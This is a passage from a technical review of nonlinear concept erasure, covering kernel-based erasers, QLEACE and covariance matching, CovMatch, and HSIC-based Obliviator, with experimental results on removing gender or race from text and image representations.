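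They note that the method could remove more directions, but did not try it. In the rings example, removing a second direction leaves one coordinate, from which an adversary can still classify 96.5% of points correctly. Removing the third leaves no coordinates. Once the class means are equal, a linear classifier cannot be used to pick the next direction, so choosing between these outcomes requires some other criterion.

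Results for linear erasers also suggest that removing more directions improves protection slowly. Shao and colleagues removed up to 30 directions from GloVe vectors with linear SAL, and nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender. A network reached 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP, which is lower than the 97% in the transfer experiment, but the comparison is loose because the two experiments prepared their data and networks differently.

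### The way back is approximate

The adversaries received the output of the network that maps words back to 300 dimensions, so errors in that step may also have helped them. If every erased feature vector had an exact pre-image, erasure with a Gaussian kernel would protect against every adversary. The new word vectors would have the same mean features for each gender, and two distributions with the same mean features under this kernel must be identical (see "Minimizing kernel dependence: HSIC and Obliviator"). The new vectors would therefore be independent of gender.

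With the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, every input has a feature vector of length 1, because exp(−γ‖x − x‖²) = 1. Projecting out a direction shortens any feature vector that has a component along it, so no input maps exactly to the projected vector. The pre-image network can at best produce an input whose features are close to that vector.

The network's average relative error is 1.81%, but being close on average may not be enough. In the cubic eraser of the table above, the products of three coordinates make up only 0.2% of the feature vector's squared length, so the network could get all of them wrong and still have a small error. Yet the polynomial adversary gives these products about a quarter of its weight. Also, if the corrected vectors still differ from word to word, no information is lost, as "What blocks a guarantee against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries" explains.

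Approximate pre-images cannot explain every failure. The linear kernel has exact pre-images, because a word vector with one direction removed is still an ordinary vector, yet linear erasure failed just as badly. Training a nonlinear network directly on the 1,024 erased features could show how much the pre-image mapping contributes to the failures of the other kernels. Ravfogel and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on those features.

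### How far the evidence reaches

The exhaustive RKHS hypothesis is that a suitable kernel exists, and 31 failures cannot disprove that. Ravfogel and colleagues correctly write in their results that the experiment does not support the hypothesis, but the data do not justify the claim in their conclusion that the experiment contradicts it.

The experiment also covers only one concept, binary gender, in static word vectors. It uses the most strongly gendered words, which may be easier to tell apart than the classes of a less clear-cut concept. For the BERT biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues reported how well occupation information survived but not whether other adversaries could recover gender. Shao and colleagues tested kSAL only against the eraser's own kernel, and they acknowledge that an adversary outside the chosen class might exploit more complex correlations.

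Another limit is that the Gaussian, Laplace and polynomial adversaries all had a larger γ than any eraser of the same kind, so the experiment tested only whether protection carries over to a more nonlinear kernel. A more nonlinear eraser might have done better, although the most nonlinear ones that Ravfogel and colleagues tried protected least against their own kernels.

All 31 erasers also came from one approximate algorithm, so their failure does not rule out other uses of kernels. Obliviator, for example, uses them to measure how strongly the finished output depends on the concept. Nonlinear erasure was still largely an open problem according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), and in October 2026 Simai and colleagues judged that existing nonlinear methods offered only limited guarantees of complete removal.

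## Erasing means and covariances

Ravfogel and colleagues equalized the two genders' means in a kernel's feature space, but they could map the result back to ordinary vectors only approximately. A degree-2 polynomial kernel's features are single coordinates and products of two coordinates, so two classes have the same feature means exactly when they have the same means and covariances in the original space. With this kernel, an eraser can avoid the mapping by changing the representations directly to try to match the classes' means and covariances.

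A neuron's activations can differ in spread between two kinds of text, as the two rings do. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is steadily active on hate speech but varies widely on other text, with the same average activation on both.

### Polynomial classifiers

Quirke and Belrose extend the equal-means condition of *LEACE* to polynomial classifiers. A polynomial classifier of degree N scores each concept value with a weighted sum of a constant and products of up to N coordinates, so a linear classifier has degree 1. The average of a product of n coordinates is a *moment* of order n. The means are therefore the first-order moments, and the covariances can be computed from the first- and second-order moments.

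The theorem states that no polynomial classifier of degree N has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if

E[Xᵢ₁ · … · Xᵢₙ | Z = z] = E[Xᵢ₁ · … · Xᵢₙ]

for every concept value z, every choice of n coordinates and every n from 1 to N. The proof follows the linear one, with one change: a classifier's average score over a class now depends on all the class's moments up to order N, instead of on its mean alone.

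The converse holds if the loss has bounded derivatives and if raising the score for a concept value j has the same nonzero effect on the loss for all examples of the other classes. Cross-entropy meets these conditions. Suppose no polynomial of degree N achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess. Then no small change to a weight can lower the loss, so the derivative with respect to every weight is zero. Raising the score for j lowers the loss on examples of class j and raises it on the others, and the derivative for the constant term is zero only if these two effects balance. When they do, the derivative for a product of coordinates is zero only if the product has the same average inside class j as outside it.

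For N = 2, the classes must have equal means and equal covariances. The two rings do not meet this condition because their variances differ. As in the linear case, the guarantee covers expected loss but not accuracy.

### The nearest common covariance

The theorem does not specify which mean and covariance the classes should share. Quirke and Belrose choose the pair that minimizes the average squared distance the data must move, and call the method QLEACE (quadratic LEACE).

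They find this pair with optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. Movement is measured here by the mean squared distance the points travel, and its minimum is the squared *2-Wasserstein distance*. For any two distributions, this minimum is at least as large as for Gaussians with the same means and covariances. A map that only shifts and stretches the data gives it the required mean and covariance with the same mean squared distance as in the Gaussian case. The best target is therefore the one for Gaussian classes, even if the real classes are not Gaussian.

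That target is the *barycenter* of the Gaussians, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from them, weighted by class frequency. Let class i have frequency pᵢ, mean mᵢ and covariance matrix Cᵢ. The common mean m is the weighted average of the class means, which is the overall mean of the data. The common covariance C is the only positive definite matrix that satisfies

C = Σᵢ pᵢ √(√C · Cᵢ · √C),

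where √ stands for the matrix square root. Each example x of class i then moves to

Tᵢ(x) = m + Aᵢ(x − mᵢ), with Aᵢ = (√Cᵢ)⁻¹ · √(√Cᵢ · C · √Cᵢ) · (√Cᵢ)⁻¹.

AᵢCᵢAᵢ equals C, so every class ends up with covariance C. The simpler matrix √C · (√Cᵢ)⁻¹ would also do this, but it can rotate the data and so move points farther than necessary. Aᵢ only stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes.

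C appears on both sides of its equation. According to *Fixed-point iterations for several dissimilarity measure barycenters in the Gaussian case* (2022), a closed-form solution exists only for two classes. QLEACE uses an iteration from Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*. It starts from any positive definite matrix S and repeatedly replaces S with

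(√S)⁻¹ · (Σᵢ pᵢ √(√S · Cᵢ · √S))² · (√S)⁻¹.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to C. They also prove that the barycenter has a lower total variance than the classes have on average, unless all the classes have the same covariance.

In one dimension, the equation sets the common standard deviation to the weighted average of the class standard deviations. Suppose two equally common classes have mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The common standard deviation is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so QLEACE multiplies one class by 2 and the other by 2/3. The average squared movement is 1, and the average variance falls from 5 to 4. Keeping the variance at 5 would have required an average squared movement of about 1.06.

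The rings are a two-dimensional version of this example, and their standard deviations also differ by a factor of 3. QLEACE doubles the inner ring's radius from 1 to 2 and shrinks the outer ring's from 3 to 2. The rings then coincide, so no classifier can tell them apart. This works because the two classes differ only in scale. QLEACE also erases a concept completely if every class is Gaussian, since a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian distribution.

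### Matching one class to the other

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) had already matched the means and covariances of two classes by leaving one unchanged and moving the other, using the same formula for the stretching matrix. The average squared movement is larger than when both classes move to a mean and covariance between the two. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, it is 2 instead of 1.

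Singh and colleagues moved the men's biographies in Bias in Bios toward the women's and then trained a logistic regression to predict occupations. They measured the typical difference, across occupations, between how often the classifier recognized men's occupations and how often it recognized women's.

| Model | Gap before erasure | LEACE | Equal means and covariances | Occupation accuracy, before and after matching |
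|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.093 | 79.9% → 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.070 | 67.6% → 66.0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 78.6% → 78.3% |

Matching covariances narrowed the gap more than LEACE did in all three models. In a similar experiment on tweets, with dialect as the concept and sentiment as the task, it did no better than matching means alone.

The method also stops biographies from clustering by gender, at least on average. The expected squared distance between two random members of the same class is twice the class's total variance. For members of different classes, it is the sum of the two total variances plus the squared distance between the means. These are equal once the means and covariances match. Local clusters could remain, but only about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, roughly the random baseline.

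### Edits that depend on the label

LEACE applies the same function to every point, but QLEACE uses a different map for each class, so anyone who uses it must know the concept value of every point they edit. For example, a recruiter would need to know an applicant's gender to remove it from the applicant's representation.

Singh and colleagues avoided this by predicting gender with a small neural network, which was right for 96.8% of biographies in the development set. The misclassified biographies get the wrong edit, so the moments match only approximately. But because the predicted label depends only on the representation, so does the edit, and it therefore cannot add information about the concept.

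Using the true labels for erasure can add information. Suppose a representation is a single number, and two classes, A and B, are equally common. In class A, the number is ±1 with probability 7/9 and ±3 with probability 2/9. In class B, it is ±1 with probability 4/9 and ±3 with probability 5/9. Positive and negative signs are equally likely in each case. The best classifier guesses A for ±1 and B for ±3, and is right two-thirds of the time.

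The standard deviations are 5/3 and 7/3, so the common value is 2. QLEACE multiplies class A by 6/5 and class B by 6/7:

| Class | Values before | Values after | Mean after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±1, ±3 | ±1.2, ±3.6 | 0 | 4 |
| B | ±1, ±3 | ±0.86, ±2.57 | 0 | 4 |

After erasure, no quadratic classifier has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But the classes no longer share any values, so a lookup table with eight entries identifies the class every time, whereas the best possible accuracy before erasure was 67%.

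Quirke and Belrose describe the same problem for images. Pixel values are bounded, so all images lie inside a box with one dimension per pixel value. QLEACE turns the box into a differently shaped parallelepiped for each class, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognize the shapes.

### Backfiring

Quirke and Belrose tested the erasers by erasing the class label from sets of small images and training new networks to predict it. The main data set was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and cats. Earlier work suggests that neural networks learn from means and covariances first and from higher-order statistics later, so if an eraser works, the networks should learn more slowly or end with a higher loss.

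Their summary measure is the *prequential description length*, the area under the curve that plots a network's loss on validation data against the size of its training set. A higher value means the label is harder to learn. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-10 after Quirke and Belrose rescaled each pixel value to mean 0 and variance 1. The next subsection explains ALF-QLEACE and gradient-based erasure, which are both approximate methods.

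| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE slowed the two simpler networks more than LEACE did, as intended. With ConvNeXt, it cut the description length to a third of the value for unedited images, an effect Quirke and Belrose call *backfiring*.

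Backfiring appears late in training. At first, ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned more slowly on images edited with QLEACE than with any other eraser. After about 16 epochs, or passes through the training data, their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Swin learned slowly for so long that its description length stayed above the unedited value, so the table does not show its backfiring. If training had stopped after ten epochs, QLEACE would have looked like the strongest eraser for both networks.

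Simple networks are not immune. On CIFARNet, another image data set, backfiring occurred in all the fully connected networks with two or three layers.

### Approximate methods

ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) avoids adding information by applying the same projection to every point. It starts with LEACE, which equalizes the means. It then compares each class's covariance matrix Cᵢ with the average covariance matrix C̄ and finds the class and direction whose variance differs most from the average. This direction is a singular vector of Cᵢ − C̄. ALF-QLEACE projects it out, recomputes the covariances and repeats. In the worst case, the covariances become equal only after it has removed every direction.

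The rings are such a worst case. Their variances differ by the same amount in every direction, so ALF-QLEACE can only delete an arbitrary direction. A classifier that labels a point "outer ring" when the absolute value of its remaining coordinate exceeds 1 is right for 89% of points, and deleting that coordinate too leaves nothing. QLEACE erases the concept and keeps each point's angle, but it needs the labels.

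On the original CIFAR-10 images, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though LEACE is its first step. On the rescaled images in the table, it did so only for ConvNeXt and Swin, and the Swin result varied a lot between runs. A projection cannot add information about the label, so the images must have become easier for the networks to use. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing directions in which classes have very different variances acts as data augmentation by partly evening out the data's variances. They rescaled the pixels to test this, but the results were ambiguous.

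Gradient-based moment erasure uses an optimizer to edit the pixels of the data set directly. The optimizer reduces a weighted sum of three terms: the squared distance between each class's mean and the overall mean, the corresponding distance for covariances, and the distance between the edited and original images. The edited images remain easy for people to recognize, unlike those from QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE. This approach increased the description length for every architecture and never caused backfiring. It could still backfire in principle, because the changes to an image depend on its label.

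It has two main practical weaknesses. In fully connected networks, it slowed learning much less than QLEACE, so some quadratic information may have survived. It also produces an edited data set instead of a function that can be applied to new data, so it cannot be used in a system that receives new CVs every day.

Quirke and Belrose conclude that practitioners should use quadratic erasure with caution, and that LEACE is the more reliable way to make a concept harder to learn. In their conclusion they attribute backfiring to all their quadratic methods, but in their results they report it only for QLEACE. The label-free version has a different problem. It sometimes made learning slightly easier than it was on unedited images.

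The experiments also differ from the usual erasure task. They measure how quickly a network learns the erased label from images, but not how much the edits hurt performance on other tasks. A probe for gender on BERT representations might behave differently.

### CovMatch

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested a simple covariance eraser on language models. Their CovMatch handles concepts with two values and follows LEACE. It subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's:

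ΔC = C₊ − C₋.

Each eigenvalue of ΔC is the difference between the two classes' variances along its eigenvector. CovMatch projects out the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The new representation is x − DDᵀx, where the columns of D are these two eigenvectors.

CovMatch is closer to ALF-QLEACE than to the work by Singh and colleagues, though Avitan and colleagues present it as a special case of the latter. With two classes, the covariance matrices differ from their average by ΔC/2 and −ΔC/2, so two steps of ALF-QLEACE remove the same two directions as CovMatch.

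A low-rank projection is also easier to fit than QLEACE, which needs an invertible covariance matrix for each class and therefore more examples per class than the representation has coordinates. Avitan and colleagues had 7,200 training examples per setting, about 3,600 per class, but their largest model's representations have 5,376 coordinates.

They tested 13 language models with three concepts each, which gives 39 settings. The concepts were gender in Bias in Bios, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) and the safety of a response. For each concept, they also measured accuracy on a control task, which for gender was predicting occupation. They took representations from each model's middle layer and measured leakage by training a new neural network with 128 hidden units.

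When erasure could lower control accuracy by at most 3 points, mean leakage was 18.6 points after LEACE and 8.9 points after LEACE with CovMatch. The first mean covers all 39 settings. The second covers 38, because it excludes gender in Gemma-3-12B, where occupation accuracy fell by 8.7 points with CovMatch. This exclusion does not make CovMatch look better than it is, since its mean leakage is still 8.9 points when the limit is 10 points and all 39 settings count.

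The same setting reveals a weakness of the probe. After LEACE alone, the probe's accuracy on gender was exactly at chance, 53.9%, but after CovMatch it was 60.6%. CovMatch cannot have added information about gender, since it applies one projection to all points. An adversary could run CovMatch on the LEACE output and get the same 60.6%. The probe must therefore have failed to learn after LEACE, and it may have failed in other cases where it scored at chance.

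The average is 8.9 points, but there are large differences between concepts. The table shows the probe's mean accuracy over the 13 models, with no limit on the loss of control accuracy.

| Concept | Chance | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | Change in control accuracy with CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | −0.9 points |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | −1.6 points |
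| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | +0.8 points |

In Mistral-7B, for example, the probe detected sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE but only 55.1%, which is chance, after CovMatch. Removing two of several thousand directions was apparently enough to reduce the probe to chance. For gender in the same model, CovMatch lowered the probe's accuracy only from 85.1% to 81.5%.

Avitan and colleagues report that removing more than two eigenvectors did not reduce leakage further and began to harm control accuracy. They attribute the remaining eigenvectors to noise, but a concept with two values can change the variance in any number of directions, and many small differences can add up to a useful signal. Their experiments do not show whether the leakage that remained for gender came from these small differences in variance or from higher moments.

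CovMatch helped less with images. It was tested on representations from CLIP, a model that links images to text. For celebrity photographs, it reduced mean leakage over 40 facial attributes from 6.4 to 5.1 points. The control attributes in this comparison had little correlation with the erased one. Avitan and colleagues mainly use CovMatch to prepare data for MANCE++, a nonlinear method described in "Following a nonlinear probe with small local edits".

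### Moments beyond the second

Classes with equal means and covariances can still differ in their third and higher moments. Suppose a representation is again a single number. In class A it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and in class B it follows the standard normal distribution. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so LEACE, QLEACE and CovMatch all leave the representation unchanged. But a classifier that predicts A when the value is exactly 1 or −1, and B otherwise, is always right.

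The third moments are also equal, since both distributions are symmetric around zero. The fourth moment, the average of x⁴, is the first to differ. It is 1 in class A and 3 in class B, so a classifier of degree 4 can beat a constant guess.

Two classes can match in their fourth moment too and still be perfectly separable. Let class A instead be 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its variance is 3 · 1/3 = 1 and its fourth moment is 9 · 1/3 = 3, the same as for the normal distribution. The first five moments now agree, but the sixth is 9 for class A and 15 for class B. More generally, n suitably chosen points with suitable probabilities match the first 2n − 1 moments of the normal distribution. So for every degree N, there are two classes for which no polynomial classifier of degree N achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, although checking a short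 list of values separates them perfectly.

Each higher order also requires many more estimates. A representation with 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct second-order moments, about 76 million third-order moments and about 14.6 billion fourth-order moments. Avitan and colleagues stop at the second order because they consider higher moments too unstable to estimate from about 7,000 examples.

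## Minimizing kernel dependence: HSIC and Obliviator

Matching any finite number of moments cannot guarantee independence. Some kernels can be used to compare whole distributions, because two different distributions always have different mean features under them. With these kernels, the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, is zero only when they are independent. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of neural networks to reduce the HSIC between the erased representation and the concept.

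### From covariance to HSIC

HSIC extends the cross-covariance matrix between the representation x and the concept, which SAL also uses:

C = E[(z − E[z])(x − E[x])ᵀ].

Here z is the concept as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the person's concept value and 0 elsewhere. For unit vectors u and v, vᵀCu is the covariance between the projections u·x and v·z. The largest singular value of C is the largest such covariance. The sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries of C, measures the linear dependence with one number. It is zero exactly when all classes have the same mean, so it is zero for the two rings.

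A nonlinear measure uses functions in place of projections. Akbari and colleagues describe a search for two *witness functions*, f for the representation and g for the concept, that make the covariance between f(X) and g(Z) as large as possible. For the rings, a multiple of x₁² + x₂² is a good choice of f. Their conference slides show two variables whose correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.88 after suitable functions transform both.

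Both functions must come from an RKHS and have norm 1, which keeps them smooth. Without this limit, f could have a sharp peak at every data point of one class. It would then covary with the labels in the sample even if the representation and the concept were independent.

The *cross-covariance operator* is the counterpart of C for kernel features, with one entry for each pair of a representation feature and a concept feature. Each of its singular values σᵢ is the covariance between one pair of witness functions, and HSIC adds up their squares:

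HSIC(X, Z) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced this sum in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005). The largest singular value alone can also test for independence. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues proved in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (2005) that it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, if the kernels are *universal*, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function.

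The operator may be infinite, but two Gram matrices are enough to estimate HSIC from n examples:

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n².

K contains the kernel values between pairs of representations, and L contains those between pairs of concept values. The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts the averages. Computing HSIC this way doesn't require finding the witness functions.

### Why zero means independence

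For a concept with two values A and B, a linear kernel on the one-hot labels gives a simple formula:

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

where p is the frequency of A, and μ_A and μ_B are the two classes' mean feature vectors under the kernel on the representations. HSIC is therefore zero exactly when the classes have the same mean features. Under a linear kernel, this only means that they have the same mean, and under a polynomial kernel of degree N (with a constant term) that they have the same moments up to order N.

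A kernel is *characteristic* if only identical distributions have the same mean features under it. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) gives this definition and two kernels that do not meet it, the dot product and a constant. The Gaussian kernel meets it. Its features amount to waves cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for every frequency vector ω, and the squared distance between the class means, ‖μ_A − μ_B‖², is a weighted average, over all frequencies, of the squared differences between the classes' average waves. Every frequency has a positive weight, so the distance is zero only if all the average waves agree. These averages determine a distribution, so the two classes must then have the same one. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic at any bandwidth, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes.

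The kernel on the concept matters too. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) shows that HSIC detects every kind of dependence between two variables if each variable's kernel is characteristic. Unlike a linear kernel on representations, a linear kernel on one-hot labels is characteristic, because the mean of the one-hot vectors gives the probability of each concept value and so determines their distribution. In general, *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024) explains, HSIC is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the mean features of real pairs of X and Z and those of independently drawn pairs.

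### A four-point example

Suppose a representation is a single number with four equally likely values. The values −1 and 1 belong to class A, and −3 and 3 belong to class B. The Gaussian kernel with γ = 1/4 gives this Gram matrix:

| | −1 (A) | 1 (A) | −3 (B) | 3 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1 (A)** | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| **1 (A)** | 0.368 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.368 |
| **−3 (B)** | 0.368 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.0001 |
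| **3 (B)** | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The label matrix L has a 1 for each pair from the same class and a 0 for each pair from different classes. Centering turns these into ½ and −½, so the trace is half the difference between the sum of the kernel values over same-class pairs and the sum over different-class pairs. The sums are 4.736 and 1.545, so the trace is 1.596, and dividing by 4² gives an HSIC of about 0.100. With the linear kernel xy, both sums are zero, so the HSIC is zero even though the concept is a function of the number.

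Replacing each number by its sign turns −1 and −3 into −1, and 1 and 3 into 1, so each class has one point at −1 and one at 1. Both sums are now 5.472, and the HSIC is zero. The original number carried two bits of information, the concept and the sign, and the erased number keeps only the sign.

### Erasing before or after the feature map

The kernelized game and kSAL also equalize mean features, but after the feature map, so they guard only against linear classifiers on the resulting features. Akbari and colleagues want an output r(x) whose classes have the same mean features under any feature map an adversary applies to it. Equal mean features under a single characteristic kernel on r(X) are enough, because they make r(X) independent of the concept.

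Grünewälder and Khaleghi had already studied the difference between these two aims in fair machine learning. In *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2020) replace each person's features with

Φ(x) − E[Φ(X) | Z = z] + E[Φ(X)],

which subtracts the average for the person's own group and adds the overall average. They prove that among all features whose linear functions are uncorrelated with every function of the concept, these are the closest to the originals. The new features usually have no exact pre-image, so they bound the dependence that remains in the closest real input by how far away it is.

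One of their examples shows that uncorrelated features can still reveal the concept. Let X and a continuous concept Z be standard normal variables with covariance c. With a linear kernel, the new feature is X − cZ, which is independent of Z. A quadratic kernel adds the feature X² − E[X² | Z] + E[X²]. This feature is uncorrelated with Z, but it varies more when Z is far from zero, so a value far from its mean suggests an extreme Z.

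Others trained models to reduce dependence directly. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018) trains a network to produce a new version of each input, such as an edited photograph. Training lowers the HSIC between the new version and the protected attribute and raises the HSIC between the attribute and what the network removed. Sadeghi and colleagues avoided gradient training, which may stop at a poor solution. They used a simplified measure that applies nonlinear functions only to the concept, so solving a single eigenvalue problem gives the best encoder. The number of non-negative eigenvalues also gives the best number of output coordinates.

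*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) extended that measure to dependence among people with the same true label, as some definitions of fairness require. *FairSplit* (2026) continues this line of work with a Gaussian kernel on embeddings, but its theoretical analysis uses the linear kernel and therefore covers only linear dependence.

### How Obliviator works

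Obliviator edits representations in rounds. Each round starts with representations Xᵢ, which in the first round are the original ones, X. A small network with one hidden layer of 256 units turns them into an output Rᵢ. Its training minimizes

HSIC(Rᵢ, Z) − τ₁·HSIC(Rᵢ, Xᵢ) − τ₂·HSIC(Rᵢ, X) − τ₃·HSIC(Rᵢ, Y).

The first term pushes gender out of the output. The other three, weighted by τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, preserve information by keeping the output dependent on the round's input, the original representation and the labels Y of a task such as predicting occupation. The weights are 0.05, 0.02 and 4 in the *supervised* variant. The *unsupervised* variant has no task labels, so it drops the last term and sets τ₁ and τ₂ to 0.1 and 0.05.

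Akbari and colleagues keep the terms for X and Xᵢ even when task labels are available, because HSIC sums many covariances into one number and the optimization can lose the weak ones. A pattern that helps identify a rare occupation may covary only weakly with Y but strongly with X.

The second step of the round uses no neural network. It looks for functions f of the output that covary as strongly as possible with functions of Xᵢ, X and, in the supervised variant, Y. It admits only functions that have zero covariance with every function of the concept. In practice, the algorithm

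1. computes approximate kernel features of the output Rᵢ,
2. removes every direction in which these features covary with the concept,
3. solves an eigenvalue problem to rank the remaining directions by how strongly they covary with Xᵢ, X and Y,
4. keeps the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a small fraction of the largest one, 10⁻⁴ for the BERT biographies.

The values along the kept directions become the input Xᵢ₊₁ of the next round. For gender, item 2 removes a single direction and is the same linear erasure that kSAL performs. On its own, it would have kSAL's weakness, but the next round's network works on the result with a new kernel and can reduce the dependence that linear erasure missed.

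Exact Gram matrices for the biographies would be too large, so Akbari and colleagues approximate the Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features, the waves described above at randomly chosen frequencies. They use 2,500 or 6,000 features to train the first network and 1,500 to train later ones. This let them train on all the data at once, which worked better than using exact kernels on small batches.

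The repetition matters because training a single network with the same loss did not reduce gender accuracy to chance. With either one or four hidden layers, gender and occupation accuracy both fell at first and then oscillated.

### Results on BERT

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP, kSAL and three other nonlinear methods, AdS, FaRM and KRaM. They tested two kinds of BERT representations, *frozen* ones from the model as released and *fine-tuned* ones from a BERT trained further on the task, such as predicting occupations. AdS trains the language model against an adversary, and "Spreading out similar examples: rate-distortion erasure" covers FaRM and KRaM. The table shows how far above chance the probes still scored after the best competing method.

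| Data set (erased concept) | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Dial-Mention (race) | 12 points | 12 points |
| Dial-Sentiment (race) | 13 points | 9 points |
| Bias in Bios (gender) | 14 points | 8 points |

The fine-tuned column compares supervised versions of the methods, and the frozen column compares unsupervised versions. Obliviator brought the probes to about chance in all six cases and kept higher task accuracy than the other methods at every level of leakage. Some of the nonlinear competitors did worse on frozen representations than INLP, which is linear.

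The probes used to test these methods were fairly strong. For each method, Akbari and colleagues report the best of ten runs, three with a neural network and seven with differently tuned Gaussian SVMs. On the biographies, they also tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers, neither of which recovered more gender information. The five-layer network's accuracy fell to near chance even on its own training data. A flexible network could still fit that data if the eraser had only rearranged the representations, so this is better evidence than a low test score alone that the two genders' distributions overlap.

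Reducing gender accuracy to chance took a long time and lowered utility. On fine-tuned BERT, the supervised variant took about 5,900 seconds on one GPU, including 5,596 to go from 63% gender accuracy to chance. On frozen BERT, it took 750 seconds, including 488 to go from 60% to chance. The last traces of gender are also the most entangled with occupation. Simai and colleagues later compared Obliviator with their own method. When gender was at chance, they measured an occupation accuracy of about 61% for the supervised variant and 56% for the unsupervised one. Occupation accuracy after LEACE is 77%.

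Task labels helped most on the Dial data sets, where the supervised variant removed race with little loss of task information. Information about a two-valued task such as Dial-Mention is only a small part of what the representation contains, so the unsupervised variant easily loses it. Fine-tuning helped in a similar way on Dial-Mention, since it makes task information prominent before erasure starts. On the biographies, which cover 28 occupations, the two variants were closer on frozen representations, but the supervised one lost less task information in the late rounds.

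### Larger models

On frozen GPT-2 representations of the biographies, Obliviator's trade-off was close to that on BERT, while FaRM and KRaM reduced occupation accuracy almost to chance. On Llama 3.2 (1B), erasing gender lowered occupation accuracy less than on BERT. The result was best on the largest model, DeepSeek-LLM (7B), where the supervised variant reduced gender accuracy to chance with only a mild loss in occupation accuracy.

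Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. In their view, larger models keep information about gender and occupation further apart. The comparison supports the idea that the trade-off depends on the model, because the biographies and labels were the same for all four models. With any model, however, an output that is independent of gender cannot predict occupation perfectly, because women and men are unevenly distributed across the 28 occupations (see "How much information can survive perfect erasure").

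### Skewed samples

The mixture of groups in the data affects how much task accuracy is lost to erasure. Akbari and colleagues tested this on Dial-Sentiment with representations from DeepMoji, a network that learned to predict emojis in tweets. They varied the proportion of African-American English among the happy tweets from 50% to 80% and reversed the proportions among the sad tweets. The table gives sentiment accuracy as the unsupervised variant reduced the probes' accuracy on race.

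| Race accuracy | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Near-complete erasure reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point with balanced data and by 14.6 points with the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, since a skewed sample misrepresents how strongly the text depends on race.

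Better estimation would not prevent all of the loss of accuracy, because race and sentiment are truly correlated within the skewed sample. With equally many happy and sad tweets, predictions that are independent of race can be right for at most 70% of the tweets in the 80% split, so even a perfect sentiment classifier would have to become less accurate. Erasure on a skewed data set will therefore remove useful information that erasure on a representative sample would have kept.

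### Fairness

If a representation is independent of gender, so is every prediction made from it. Akbari and colleagues tested the predictions with two measures. *Demographic parity* (DP) is the absolute difference between the two groups in how often a classifier predicts each class, averaged over the classes. The second measure is the gap in recognition rates that Singh and colleagues also used. Lower values are better for both.

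| Data | DP before | DP after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, BERT | 0.0204 | 0.0147 | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| Bias in Bios, DeepSeek | 0.0205 | 0.0120 | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| Dial-Mention | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.042 |

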